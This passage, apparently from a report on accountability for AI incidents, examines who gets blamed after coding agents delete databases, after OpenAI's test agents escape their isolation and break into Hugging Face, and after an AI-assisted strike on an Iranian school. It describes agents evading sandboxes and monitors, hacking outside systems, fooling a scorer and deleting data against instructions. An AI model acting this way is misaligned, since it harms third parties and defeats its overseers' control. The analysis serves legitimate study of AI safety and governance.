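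People aren't fully reliable about their motives either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments, published by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real causes. So an engineer's explanation of an outage also needs checking. But a person remembers some of the event, while the agent may have only the text of the conversation to go on, including the customer's angry questions.

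The Replit agent was wrong about whether a rollback could recover the data. This is a reason for caution about its confession, which newspapers quoted at length and which came from the same set of exchanges.

Explanations are more useful when they describe a testable mechanism. When the agent OpenClaw deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta in 2026, she concluded that it had summarised a long conversation and lost her instruction to wait for approval, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). An engineer can test that explanation by comparing the summary with the original conversation. For PocketOS, *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* would require matching records of prompts, plans, commands and credentials, none of which depends on the agent's assessment of itself.

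Crane published his agent's confession and was still widely criticised, although the scapegoat theory predicts that a confession can shift blame from people to the machine. The developer who lost his files in September was also criticised. He received more than 1,400 replies on Reddit, which a bot summarised as saying that he had ignored basic development practices.

### Who blamed whom

In a less famous case, the user blamed himself. In February 2026 a coding agent was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club when it ran a command based on an outdated file and deleted the production database and its automated snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from a copy that AWS held internally, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. The user, Alexey Grigorev, presented the deletion as his own act rather than the agent's in the title of his account, "How I Dropped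 Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS", which is listed in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026).

| Incident | Speaker | Party blamed | Speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Lemkin, the customer | Replit, and later his own trust in the agent | Wanted his data back and a tool he could rely on |
| Replit | Masad, the chief executive | Replit's own platform | Had to reassure other customers |
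| Kiro | Anonymous AWS employees | The agent, and the engineers who let it work unattended | Unclear, though Amazon was urging its engineers to use AI tools |
| Kiro | Amazon | An employee's access rights | Sells Kiro |
| Amazon's retail site | Treadwell's original briefing note | AI-assisted changes, among other factors | Wanted fewer outages |
| Amazon's retail site | Amazon, in public | An engineer's error, and systems that let it spread | Sells AI tools and is investing heavily in AI |
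| DataTalks.Club | Grigorev, the user | Himself | Gains credibility with readers by being frank |
| PocketOS | Crane, the founder | Cursor and Railway | Owed his customers an explanation and had contacted lawyers |
| PocketOS | Railway | The agent, the broad token and its own API | Wanted to keep customers and offers tools for agents |
| PocketOS | Online critics | Crane | None obvious, though some may like to think they would have been more careful |

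### Do speakers blame whoever costs them least?

Amazon and Crane fit this idea best. Amazon blamed a permissions error and protected a product it sells. Crane blamed two suppliers and said much less about how his own company stored the token. Masad and Grigorev don't fit the idea if it means that blaming someone else is always less damaging than blaming oneself.

Accepting blame can harm a company less than disputing it. Masad would have looked bad arguing in public with a well-known customer whose data his product had just deleted, while accepting the blame meant a refund and some engineering work that Replit needed to do anyway. Railway conceded its faults after it had recovered the data, when the admission was less likely to be expensive. These explanations are plausible, but the idea that people place blame where it harms them least is hard to disprove, because one can nearly always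 find a reason why a speaker's choice fits it if reputation, sales, legal risk and goodwill all count.

A narrower claim would be easier to test, namely that companies admit to faults they can fix in the systems around an agent, but not to bad judgement by the agent they sell. Replit separated its databases, and Amazon tightened access to production. Neither told customers that its agent was too unreliable to use on live systems. Yet fixing the surrounding systems may be sound engineering as well as good public relations. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* found that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, instructions had failed to stop the agent and the data survived in a layer it could not reach.

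Who explains an incident publicly may affect who is blamed as much as the harm that person suffers from it. Elish's theory predicts that early accounts will blame the operator, but those of the Replit and PocketOS cases did not. Lemkin and Crane run their own companies and published those accounts themselves. The engineer who used Kiro was an employee, and it was the employer, Amazon, that explained the incident publicly and blamed the engineer's permissions. Amazon's statements did not name the engineer, so any damage to the engineer's reputation was probably limited to colleagues.

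Publicly reported incidents are also a biased sample. Angry customers have a reason to post, and vendors then have to defend themselves. A developer who deletes a database with an agent's help, restores it from a backup and feels foolish has little reason to tell anyone, so cases like Grigorev's are probably heavily underreported.

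## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models had done it. Unlike the incidents at Replit, Amazon and PocketOS, the break-in led to an outside investigation and a government lawsuit.

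OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents in environments meant to isolate them, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Some agents got around the isolation, communicated through an improvised message board and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, though no human had told them to attack anyone. They took credentials, some internal data and private code.

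METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). It also found that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

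### OpenAI's account in July and in August

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, under a title about partnering with Hugging Face to address the incident. In this account, the models carry out nearly all the actions. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and said they went to "extreme lengths". It disclosed that it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off, but presented this as part of measuring the models' full abilities. It also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity, but did not mention that staff had seen earlier signs of trouble.

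By 26 August OpenAI was much more critical of itself. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company wrote that the incident should never have occurred, and described several failings of its own:

- It had not given the test the safeguards that surround its products. When it later ran the model with ChatGPT's production set-up, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.
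- It had not run the monitors that check agents' written reasoning for misbehaviour. Its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous to the monitors, because OpenAI had since improved them using what it learned from the incident.
- It had not acted on early warnings. An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May.
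- Its training may have encouraged the behaviour. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. A warning shot alarms people without hurting them, but Hugging Face did suffer a break-in. By using the phrase, OpenAI also described the problem as one for AI in general rather than for one company's test, and it added that other developers' models would soon be as capable. But it wrote that the danger arises "without proper safeguards", and OpenAI had left those safeguards out. Readers can therefore take the phrase either as an admission or as a claim that this could have happened to anyone.

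Amazon and Replit had admitted faults in the systems around their agents without telling customers that the agents had poor judgement. OpenAI went further and wrote that its models' behaviour "fell well short of where we want to be". The admission probably did OpenAI less damage than it might seem, because the model behind most of the attack was never for sale, and OpenAI stressed that the protections around its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. However, some of the agents that took part ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was for sale.

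### What METR examined

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Much of what they found would count heavily against a person who had done the same things. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. They also worked on ways to falsify their own records, though METR found that they were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer rather than people. A few refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

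This reasoning is better evidence than the confessions of the Replit and PocketOS agents, because OpenAI's agents wrote it as they acted, not afterwards in reply to an angry customer. But it is still text from a language model and may not show what caused the behaviour.

METR also revised OpenAI's July account, which said the models wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had found a way to produce correct answers within hours, but wrongly believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions. An AI system classified the agents, and METR did not have time to check the results closely.

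METR had less to say about the company. At OpenAI's request, one of its seven questions was whether the test itself had contributed, and METR thought it had. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and an impossible task drives agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also launched huge numbers of agents at once and let some run for days. OpenAI's own figures show that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI could therefore have used its existing results to identify the riskiest tasks, although an unsolved task is not necessarily impossible.

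METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded most of the other questions that matter for blaming the company, including what safeguards were in place and how well they worked, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to confirm its claims.

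As a result, OpenAI's own reports contain more evidence against OpenAI than the outside investigation does. For example, OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that it had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been in training while an earlier version of the board was available.

### Hugging Face's restraint

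Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When it first disclosed the attack, no one could name a culprit other than the agent. The disclosure, quoted by Cyber Daily, compared the attack to the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting.

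After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. He thereby cleared OpenAI of meaning harm, but not of carelessness. In a statement OpenAI published, he thanked the company for its collaboration and said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. The remark sounds like mild criticism of OpenAI, and it also suits Hugging Face, whose business is built on sharing models openly.

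The two companies had practical reasons to get along. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a restricted cybersecurity programme and contributed to the 23-page report that Hugging Face released in late July (described in Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's account is therefore not wholly independent of OpenAI's.

OpenAI did not blame Hugging Face, even though the agents had used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left in public, as well as previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. Online critics had been much harsher about PocketOS's stray token. But PocketOS had chosen to run the agent that deleted its data, while Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test.

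### California's complaint

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

California's two main allegations are that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance under state law, because it could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public, and that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky practices. The case concerns danger to the public, so it does not depend on Hugging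 Face being angry with OpenAI.

Bonta cited much of the same misconduct by the agents that OpenAI had described, but blamed the company for it. He said OpenAI "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models" that cheat, deceive their monitors and carry out cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that OpenAI did this "knowingly". The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Bonta's newsletter, in which he wrote that the company had ignored red flags.

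The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, as Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports. OpenAI had called it "unprecedented". Both could be right, since the first event of its kind can still be foreseeable. Much of the best public evidence for California comes from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
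|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to an ExploitGym run and its message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone or something has gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and take it offline. |
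| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests after blocking the known weaknesses. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |

This record gave OpenAI good reason to expect that agents would try to escape again, though nobody could have predicted the target from it. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and the agents then found new ones, which is a fair defence against the charge that its isolation was poor. It does not explain why the monitors were off, because OpenAI did not need to predict the next weakness to watch the agents.

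OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, and Bonta himself called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). These incidents make it seem less fair to sue only OpenAI, but they also weaken any claim that the company could not have foreseen the danger.

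### Why no employee stands out

A moral crumple zone requires a person close to the machine who appears able to step in. In this case, tens of thousands of agents ran for days without anyone approving their commands. OpenAI normally ran such tests with reduced safeguards, so whoever launched this one had made no obvious mistake. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and employer, so, as with a driverless Waymo car, there was no customer or driver to share the blame.

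The on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the run did not need to stop come closest to being operators. They had a warning and a chance to act, as many blamed operators seemed to in hindsight. OpenAI identifies them only by role and treats the episode as a weakness in its procedures. It also wrote that, in early July, the message board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. That partly excuses the leaders, but it raises the question of why they had not learned what the responders knew in June. No employee appears to have taken public blame for the incident, and Bonta's suit is against the company.

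Three facts may have protected the staff from blame: nobody died, the company had accepted that its systems failed, and outsiders didn't know who had made the decision. In Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors could charge Rafaela Vasquez, whose whole job was to watch the road.

The next incident may have a more obvious operator. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity after one of the most severe alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is sensible, but it gives an individual a clear duty and a deadline. If alerts are frequent and mostly false, that person will be in much the same position as the engineer in the dental case who approved the sixty-first request.

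### How METR's position differed from an accident investigator's

| | METR at OpenAI | The NTSB after an air accident |
|---|---|---|
| Right to investigate | OpenAI's invitation | Federal law |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, within dates that OpenAI set | The Board decides |
| Evidence | Records and interviews that OpenAI agreed to provide | The Board can demand evidence by subpoena |
| Company's role | Could remove non-public information from the report | Helps to establish the facts |
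| Time to publication | About six weeks after the attack ended | Usually 12 to 24 months |
| Result | Findings about the agents | A probable cause and, often, safety recommendations |

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for METR but invited the team back twice, and supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers.

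The material was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, whereas an NTSB investigator does not need an airline's goodwill to investigate that airline's next crash. METR acknowledged that it knew its report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

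After the Hugging Face break-in, Bonta could compel evidence, but unlike the NTSB, he was investigating whether a company had broken the law. METR wanted to understand the agents' behaviour but could only request evidence.

The rule that keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages does not cover reports that a company publishes about itself. Boone reports that Bonta cited later OpenAI publications, including the company's October disclosure that agents inside it had been able to disable monitoring. California uses these disclosures as proof of danger, although OpenAI offers its reports as proof of good faith. Other companies may decide that publishing less is safer, which would make voluntary investigations like METR's harder to arrange.

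According to The Decoder, METR has called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would study how an agent's motives arose from its training and deployment, which METR could not do in this case.

### Headlines in July and November

Fourteen headlines, five from the first week after OpenAI's announcement and nine from November, give a rough picture of how the press presented the case:

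| Period | Headlines | OpenAI's models as grammatical subject | OpenAI as subject | California or its Attorney General as subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| November | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The Record's headline and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* made the models the grammatical subject. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) made OpenAI the subject of "says" but the model the subject of "hacked". Judging from their web addresses, a July story in The Straits Times followed the same pattern as Fatimah's, and Cyber Daily also made OpenAI the subject.

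In all nine November headlines, California or its Attorney General takes action against OpenAI. Three state what the company allegedly did wrong: ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026), Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), and Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). Two still include the word "rogue", CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) and Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The other four are by Boone, Huo, The Straits Times and The News International.

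The sample cannot show that blame moved from the agents to the company. It is small and not random, all the headlines are in English, and some of the stories draw on the same news agencies. A grammatical subject is also a crude measure of blame, since "OpenAI models" names the company too. Most importantly, the November stories report a lawsuit, which needs a defendant that the law recognises, so no headline could have said that California was suing the agents.

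Two headlines from August suggest that the wording depends more on the day's news than on a gradual change of opinion. The day after METR published its findings about the agents, they were again the subject of a headline, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Forlini (2026) covered both OpenAI's report and METR's in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and the full headline included a promise to explain what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

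## What incident databases and press coverage show

Fourteen headlines about one break-in are a small sample. The AI Incident Database is an obvious place to look for wider patterns of blame because it holds thousands of news reports on harms involving AI. Its founder, Sean McGregor, modelled it on aviation safety databases, but those contain specialist investigators' findings, while the AI database consists mostly of journalism.

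### How the database is compiled

Anyone can submit a news report to the database through a web form. Editors review the submissions and group reports on the same event into one incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes using software to speed up this task. To qualify, an event needs only a plausible argument that an AI system had a part in a harm or near miss. The editors also record the developer, the deployer and the people harmed.

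In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025. Most submitters had sent one report, but a few had sent hundreds. One of these prolific submitters said they stopped looking for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. The number of reports on an incident is therefore a poor measure of press attention. Nearly all the reports are in English, and journalists favour events that are surprising or controversial.

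The database can't show how often AI causes harm, or whether the problem is getting worse. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, including McGregor, 2026) points out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use AI, and how often each use does harm. If the number of recorded cases of coding agents deleting databases doubled in a year, the agents might have become more error-prone, twice as many firms might be using them, or reporters might have become more interested in such cases.

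Incidents also differ enormously in size. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two in 2024 and twelve in 2025, but their estimate of the number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Some of the 2025 entries described individual people, three described safety tests, and one drew on an OpenAI statement about its users as a whole.

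News reports are particularly weak on causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm. The vehicle braked unexpectedly in one and misidentified a stop sign in the other. Developers and deployers can collect the records that would distinguish such cases, but outsiders usually can't see those records.

### Who responds after an incident

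Since 2023 the editors have tagged reports that contain a response, meaning a public acknowledgement of the incident by the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports about 48 incidents, but only five met that definition. These came from cases that were hard to deny, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist messages within a day of its launch, and a security robot that ran into a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies said they wanted to learn from the incidents but did not explain what they had learned or would change.

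Other tagged reports quote a company's reply to a journalist or regulator, and in these replies the company often blamed somebody else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under fake authors' names, its publisher said that a supplier had assured it that humans had written them. After an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, its developer said that customers could adapt the model to their own practice.

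One might expect more accountability when everyone knows which company built and ran the system. Richards and colleagues found no sign of this:

| Developer and deployer | Share of all 962 incidents | Share of the 48 incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| Known, and the same organisation | 45% | 33% |
| Both unknown | 9.4% | 29% |

On these figures, about 4% of the incidents in the first row had a tagged response, compared with about 15% in the second. The responses in the second row came from people other than the developer, because an unknown developer cannot issue a statement. Most of those incidents involved deepfakes. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, 21 tagged reports recorded how parents, the school, the police and legislators responded. The comparison is good evidence that people demand action when they have nobody to hold responsible.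 It is much weaker evidence that known companies avoid having to answer, and the shortfall in the first row could be chance, since about 16 incidents there had a tagged response and an even spread would give about 22.

Richards and colleagues also tentatively suggest that harmed organisations get fuller responses than harmed individuals. When Tay harmed users, Microsoft published a blog post. When another of its systems harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened a formal inquiry within a month. The idea is plausible, because organisations have lawyers and are often business partners, but two cases at one company can't establish it. Regulation may matter more. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, a company harmed users with a system it had both developed and deployed. Legislators held the company to account in three of these, and the response in the other four was mostly slight.

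Richards and colleagues found no case of a large technology company responding to an incident involving its language model in another business's product, although such companies did respond to some similar incidents with chatbots they had deployed themselves. This finding is the most relevant to AI agents, and Anthropic's apparent silence after the PocketOS deletion fits it.

### Counts that cover agents

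General incident databases do not consistently record what an agent was allowed to do or whether anyone had to approve its actions. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, tried to fill this gap with 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including the press, security advisories and court records, and merged duplicates.

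| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| The system failed without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher or vendor disclosed a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the records are warnings about what could happen. In 336 records a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues stress that the 24% is not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. The figure also depends heavily on which sources they used. One website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none involving real harm, and excluding it raises the figure to 31%.

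The same problem weakens the evidence that human supervision reduces harm. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems and 8% of those on systems that needed a person's approval. But the second group contains only two records of attacks or failures in actual use. The rest are disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm, whatever the system.

Kumar and colleagues separate cases where the agent acted from those where a person acted on its output. Kiro's deletion would fall in the first group, and the case of the Amazon engineer who followed an AI tool's bad advice would fall in the second. Even when correct, these labels establish only cause, not blame. One curator assigned them and a second reviewer checked them, but the reviewer could see the curator's choices, so there is no independent measure of agreement. They marked the label as debatable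 in 113 records, nearly a quarter of the total. If specialists with time to read the sources find it this hard to decide who acted, early news reports are unlikely to be consistently right about it.

Database entries can themselves present a narrative about what caused an incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news stories into incidents and adds AI-generated summaries, which it does not present as its official view. The summary in its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". It names Cursor and Claude, but does not mention Railway or the overly powerful token. Part of the text has to justify why the event counts as an AI incident, which encourages a focus on the AI. A count of the culprits named in such entries would therefore partly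 reflect the format.

### How reporters describe a crash

A more direct approach is to study the language of the coverage. In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, the sociologist Jack Stilgoe examined public accounts of a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a truck crossing its path and the car's owner died. According to Richards and colleagues, Stilgoe asked what people had learned from the crash and what they had ignored. He describes "haphazard social learning", in which institutions make sense of a new technology as they react to events. On this view, an early argument over whether to call a crash a driver's mistake or a defect can influence how regulators later divide liability. Stilgoe's study is a close reading of one case, so it can't show how often reporters blame drivers.

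Richards and colleagues found some coverage that doesn't fit Elish's theory. Their data includes 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, several of them with parked emergency vehicles. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, a journalist noted that this was the third reported crash of its kind and asked why Tesla was allowed to sell a system it admitted was unfinished. The journalist probably focused on Tesla rather than the driver partly because three similar crashes suggest a fault in the cars that Tesla could have foreseen, while a single crash could be put down to a careless driver.

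This is an example rather than a measurement. Two of the researchers labelled each incident by the kind of people harmed and checked each other's labels, but they did not record whom each article blamed. The database's own categories would not have helped much, because they list Tesla as both developer and deployer and the driver as a user. They do not show how responsibility was divided between driver and company, which the jury in the McGee case had to decide.

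### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts are higher, including the 182 deaths reported by Iranian state media.

The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System software to plan its strikes. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combined radar, satellite and other data into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to hit a target, and proposed ways to do so. With its help, the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

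There is good evidence that the United States carried out the strike. Two US officials described preliminary military findings in March that it had, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), although President Trump had claimed otherwise. The school was also visible to anyone who checked. Satellite images analysed by the *New York Times* and described by Futurism show that a fence separated it from the neighbouring military base by 2016.

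The Pentagon had still not published its findings as of 26 November, according to O'Connor. Investigators sent them in April to US Central Command, which ran the campaign. An official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covered the pressure from Congress that month to release the findings. Claims about why the military chose this target therefore rest mainly on anonymous sources and on people with something to defend.

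Within days of a deadly strike on a school in Iran, some suspected that AI was to blame. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to say whether AI had played any part. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) later blamed humans instead, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who said that human analysts had missed public information about the school and changes in the satellite images. Much of this account describes how the military usually selects fixed targets and what reviewers "would have" done, so it is weaker evidence about this strike than the headline suggests.

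In July, press attention turned to people higher in the hierarchy. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence because of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets. If this is true, the system was designed to catch the analysts' mistake, and much of the blame belongs to whoever decided to go ahead without the checks.

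Press coverage returned to AI's role in September, when Bloomberg reported on the unreleased review. Officials involved in the review listed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing factors. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, published that month, reported that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir could be right even if Maven did recommend the school, because software that works as designed will still produce a bad recommendation from an old record.

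Anthropic, whose model Claude worked with Maven, also pointed to the people in charge. Its chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets, but that a human made the final decisions. Amnesty International USA accused him of shifting blame to an unnamed human. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes a person made the final decision in Minab. He is probably right, but final approval is weak evidence of control if the person had only moments to review each target, as Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, described the work to O'Connor.

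The headlines were often simpler than the articles beneath them:

| Article | Culprit in the headline | What the article adds |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, March | Humans, and not AI | It is unclear whether anyone asked for a computer check of the images. |
| Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, September | AI, according to the Pentagon | AI is one of several factors, and the source is Bloomberg's report on an unreleased review. |
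| *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, September | Palantir's AI, as the origin of the strike | Excessive use of the AI contributed, along with wrong intelligence and old images. |
| O'Connor, November | AI, which "betrayed" the war | Former officials say the systems largely did what their programmers intended. |

The two September articles draw on the same Bloomberg report, and both present a contributing factor as the main cause. Four articles are too few to represent the wider coverage, but measuring blame from headlines alone could overstate how much of it falls on the machine.

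"Over-reliance on AI" is also an odd way to blame AI, because it describes a mistake made by people. The phrase could refer to an analyst who trusted a recommendation, commanders who demanded more targets than their staff could check, or the political leaders who cut the staff. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, and that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to protect civilians. Some targeting experts want more automation for the same reason. According to The Decoder, they hope an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps would flag suspicious targets for a person to review.

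The unpublished review could settle several of these disputes. It might show who saw the warnings, how long the reviewers had, and whether Maven's recommendation came from the outdated record that the analysts had failed to correct. Until it is published, officials can speak of "human error" without saying whose error it was, as some did to the *New York Times* in March.

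## Workplace evidence: supervising agents and answering for them

It is easier to measure how carefully people check a machine's proposals in an office than in a war, because coding agents can record every request for permission and every answer. In 2026 Anthropic published two sets of figures on Claude Code, its coding agent, that help readers judge whether an engineer who approves a harmful command had a fair chance of stopping it.

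### How often people notice a dangerous request

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably for harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. When the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic thinks people examine plans more closely, but plans may also need changing more often than single commands.

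A better test is whether people notice a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

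In the supervised version of the dental case, the engineer approved the sixty-first request. If the experiment is a fair guide, about 19 out of 20 people would have done the same, so in the Path Model's terms the engineer had little capacity to prevent the loss. The testers were not working on their own projects, however, and might have taken more care with a clinic's real records. But they also knew they were in a study, and the command in the dental case looked more like a sensible repair than those in the experiment.

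Anthropic had already called this loss of attention, a form of automation complacency, "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company published the experiment to justify changing its product. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans have started in "auto mode", in which a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but points out that 11% would still have gone through.

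Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

### Letting agents run

Many users had stopped approving individual commands before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

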